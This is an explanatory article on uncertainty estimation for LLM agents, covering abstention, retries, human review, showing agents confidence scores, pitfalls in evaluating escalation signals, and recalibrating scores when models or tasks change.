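The Python library AgentUQ uses log-probabilities to choose from a range of responses. The agent can continue, add a note to the log, rewrite a doubtful part, retry the step, do a trial run, ask for confirmation or stop. The documentation contains no claim that AgentUQ can tell whether an output is true, and the library's existence isn't evidence that these responses help.

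Abstaining works when the system can still withhold the output. When Kumar and colleagues rejected the riskiest 20% of finished runs, the success rate among the rest rose from 80.3% to 88.2%, although about half of the rejected runs had succeeded. Stopping runs midway does more harm. With a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, it cut output tokens by 28% but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

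Asking the user makes more sense when the request is ambiguous. At Capital One, a staff member's question about the payment deadline for one type of card may match documents about several subtypes. Asking which subtype they mean could resolve the ambiguity, whereas withholding the answer leaves them with nothing. Asking the user to confirm an action is less useful if they can't tell whether the action is right.

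Retrying is suitable only when the agent can safely repeat its actions. For research agents, retrying after completion worked better than intervening midway. ERGO's resets are a form of retry for conversations.

When doubtful outputs go to a person for review, the remaining outputs are more accurate overall, but they may still be too unreliable to use unchecked. Zhao and colleagues used their second model's score to accept the more confident half of an agent's tool calls. Accuracy among the accepted calls rose from 69% to 74% on BFCL and from 37% to 52% on xLAM, so nearly half of the accepted xLAM calls were still wrong.

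The score can also be used to choose which calls to review when the number of reviews is fixed. Zhao and colleagues corrupted one call in each xLAM run and allowed one call per run to be reviewed. Choosing the call by its score led to a repair in 92% of runs, compared with 42% for a random choice. Natural errors may be harder to find than inserted ones.

Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, intervene when CURA raised an alarm. The alarm went off in 38 of the tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. When Opus 5 instead planned all 70 tasks from the start, 23 also succeeded. But the researchers consider 13 of the successes in each group consistent with ordinary variation between runs, and they didn't test interventions at random times.

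The overall estimate, a rise from 290 to 305 solved tasks, may also be too high, because the researchers reran the failures but only the 46 successes that had triggered an alarm. Some failures could have succeeded on the rerun by luck, while the other 244 successes were never rerun and so couldn't become failures.

### Showing the agent its score

Zhao and colleagues also added the score to each tool result, so that the agent could decide for itself whether to change its approach. Task success rose by 0.119 on NL2BASH, a set of shell-command tasks, and by 0.137 on AppWorld. They then repeated the experiment with random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of the score.

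| What the agent saw | NL2BASH (193 tasks) | AppWorld (417 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, but no score | 38.9% | – |
| Random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Verdict only | 43.0% | – |
| Teacher forcing only | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On NL2BASH, the combined score beat the random number by 0.078, a statistically significant difference. On AppWorld, the agent solved 46 tasks only with the real score and 44 only with the random number, so the whole gain there could have come from showing the agent any number.

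The likely reason is that most failures on AppWorld produce an error message that already describes the problem to the agent, while shell commands often fail without one. The displayed score was also uninformative on AppWorld, with a task-level AUROC of at most 0.47, compared with 0.64 on NL2BASH.

Even on NL2BASH, the random scores are an imperfect control. The real scores stayed fairly close to 0.64, while 9% of the random ones were below 0.10 and might have led the agent to abandon good work. Showing the agent the real scores in shuffled order would be a fairer comparison.

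In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used misplaced scores as a control. They asked agents to review their finished tool calls, with scores attached either to the right calls or to the wrong ones. On xLAM, correctly placed scores helped both agents more. They made no significant difference on NESTFUL or BFCL, where the agents could check a call by recalculating or rereading the result.

### Five errors in testing an escalation signal

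A signal can predict errors well and still be a poor reason to call a larger model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe five evaluation errors, several of which they had made themselves. They sampled ten answers from a small model and used a simple form of semantic entropy to decide when to call a large one. Their main test used Gemma-3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

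1. **Not stating what the signal predicts.** On GSM8K, semantic entropy predicted whether the small model was wrong with an AUROC of 0.871. It predicted whether the large model would correct the error with an AUROC of only 0.734.
2. **Leaving out a difficulty baseline.** On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations reached 0.839 and 0.830 without calling a model. On GSM8K, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649, so semantic entropy contained more than difficulty there.
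3. **Not checking how much there is to gain.** The large model solved 65.6% of the arithmetic problems alone. Choosing the right model every time would have raised this to 67.7%, so even a perfect signal could add only 2.1 points.
4. **Hiding the cost of sampling.** The system pays for ten small-model answers to every question, including the ones it never escalates.
5. **Generalising from one benchmark.** A score based on average log-probability had an AUROC of about 0.43 on the arithmetic problems and 0.65 on GSM8K.

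The sampling cost can outweigh the benefit. If the system samples k answers, escalates a share r of questions, and pays γ times as much for a large-model answer as for a small-model one, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only when

γ > k / (1 − r)

On GSM8K, escalating 56% of questions to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. But with ten samples per question and a cost ratio of 12, each question cost 16.7 units on average, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Using five samples reduced the cost to 11.6 units, with 52.0% accuracy. The ratio of 12 is based on the models' sizes, so actual prices could differ.

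Pishehvar and colleagues also tested a signal that needed less computation, which looked up the outcomes of similar past questions. With a default threshold of 0.5, its decisions about whether to escalate were right for 73% of questions, while never escalating would have been right for 80%. Their positive result for semantic entropy comes from one benchmark and one pair of models, so by their own fifth criterion it needs testing on others.

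### When the model or the tasks change

A model's confidence can be too low on one set of tasks and too high on another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked four models to recommend items and state their confidence. All four were underconfident on a film catalogue, where at most 2.7% of recommendations were hallucinated, and overconfident on a toy catalogue, where about half or more were hallucinated. A correction fitted on films would have raised the confidence scores for toys, which were already too high.

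Changing the model can also invalidate a guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues applied CURA's original threshold to runs planned by a stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled. The operator therefore needs new labels after either kind of change.

Before changing the score, an operator can find out what is wrong with it by dividing outputs with similar scores by kind of task and comparing their success rates. If the score overstates the success rate by about the same amount in every group, recalibration can fix the problem. If one group succeeds much less often than the others, as with the questions about minutes and hours, the operator needs a signal that distinguishes that group.

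Dey and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The test treats all answers to one question as a single unit because they often share the same mistake, and counting them separately would make a chance pattern look significant.

When labels for the new tasks are scarce, Dey and colleagues train a classifier on the old tasks to predict which answers are correct. They apply it to unlabelled answers from the new tasks and fit an isotonic curve to its predictions. In six tests with two models of about 3 billion parameters, this curve's mean squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of a curve fitted to the old labels. Using the classifier's predictions directly reduced the error further in all six tests. But if the classifier is consistently too optimistic on the new tasks, the curve will be too, and more unlabelled answers won't reveal the problem.

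They therefore require some new labels before adopting a recalibrated score. Their test works like a bet that starts with a $1 stake. The stake grows on each labelled question where the new score has a smaller squared error than the old one, and shrinks where its error is larger. If the new score is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so the operator adopts the new score only if the stake is at least $20 at the end. The required amount is higher when there are several candidate scores. In 47,400 replayed comparisons, this rule adopted a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional test, and they found no case where it adopted a worse one.
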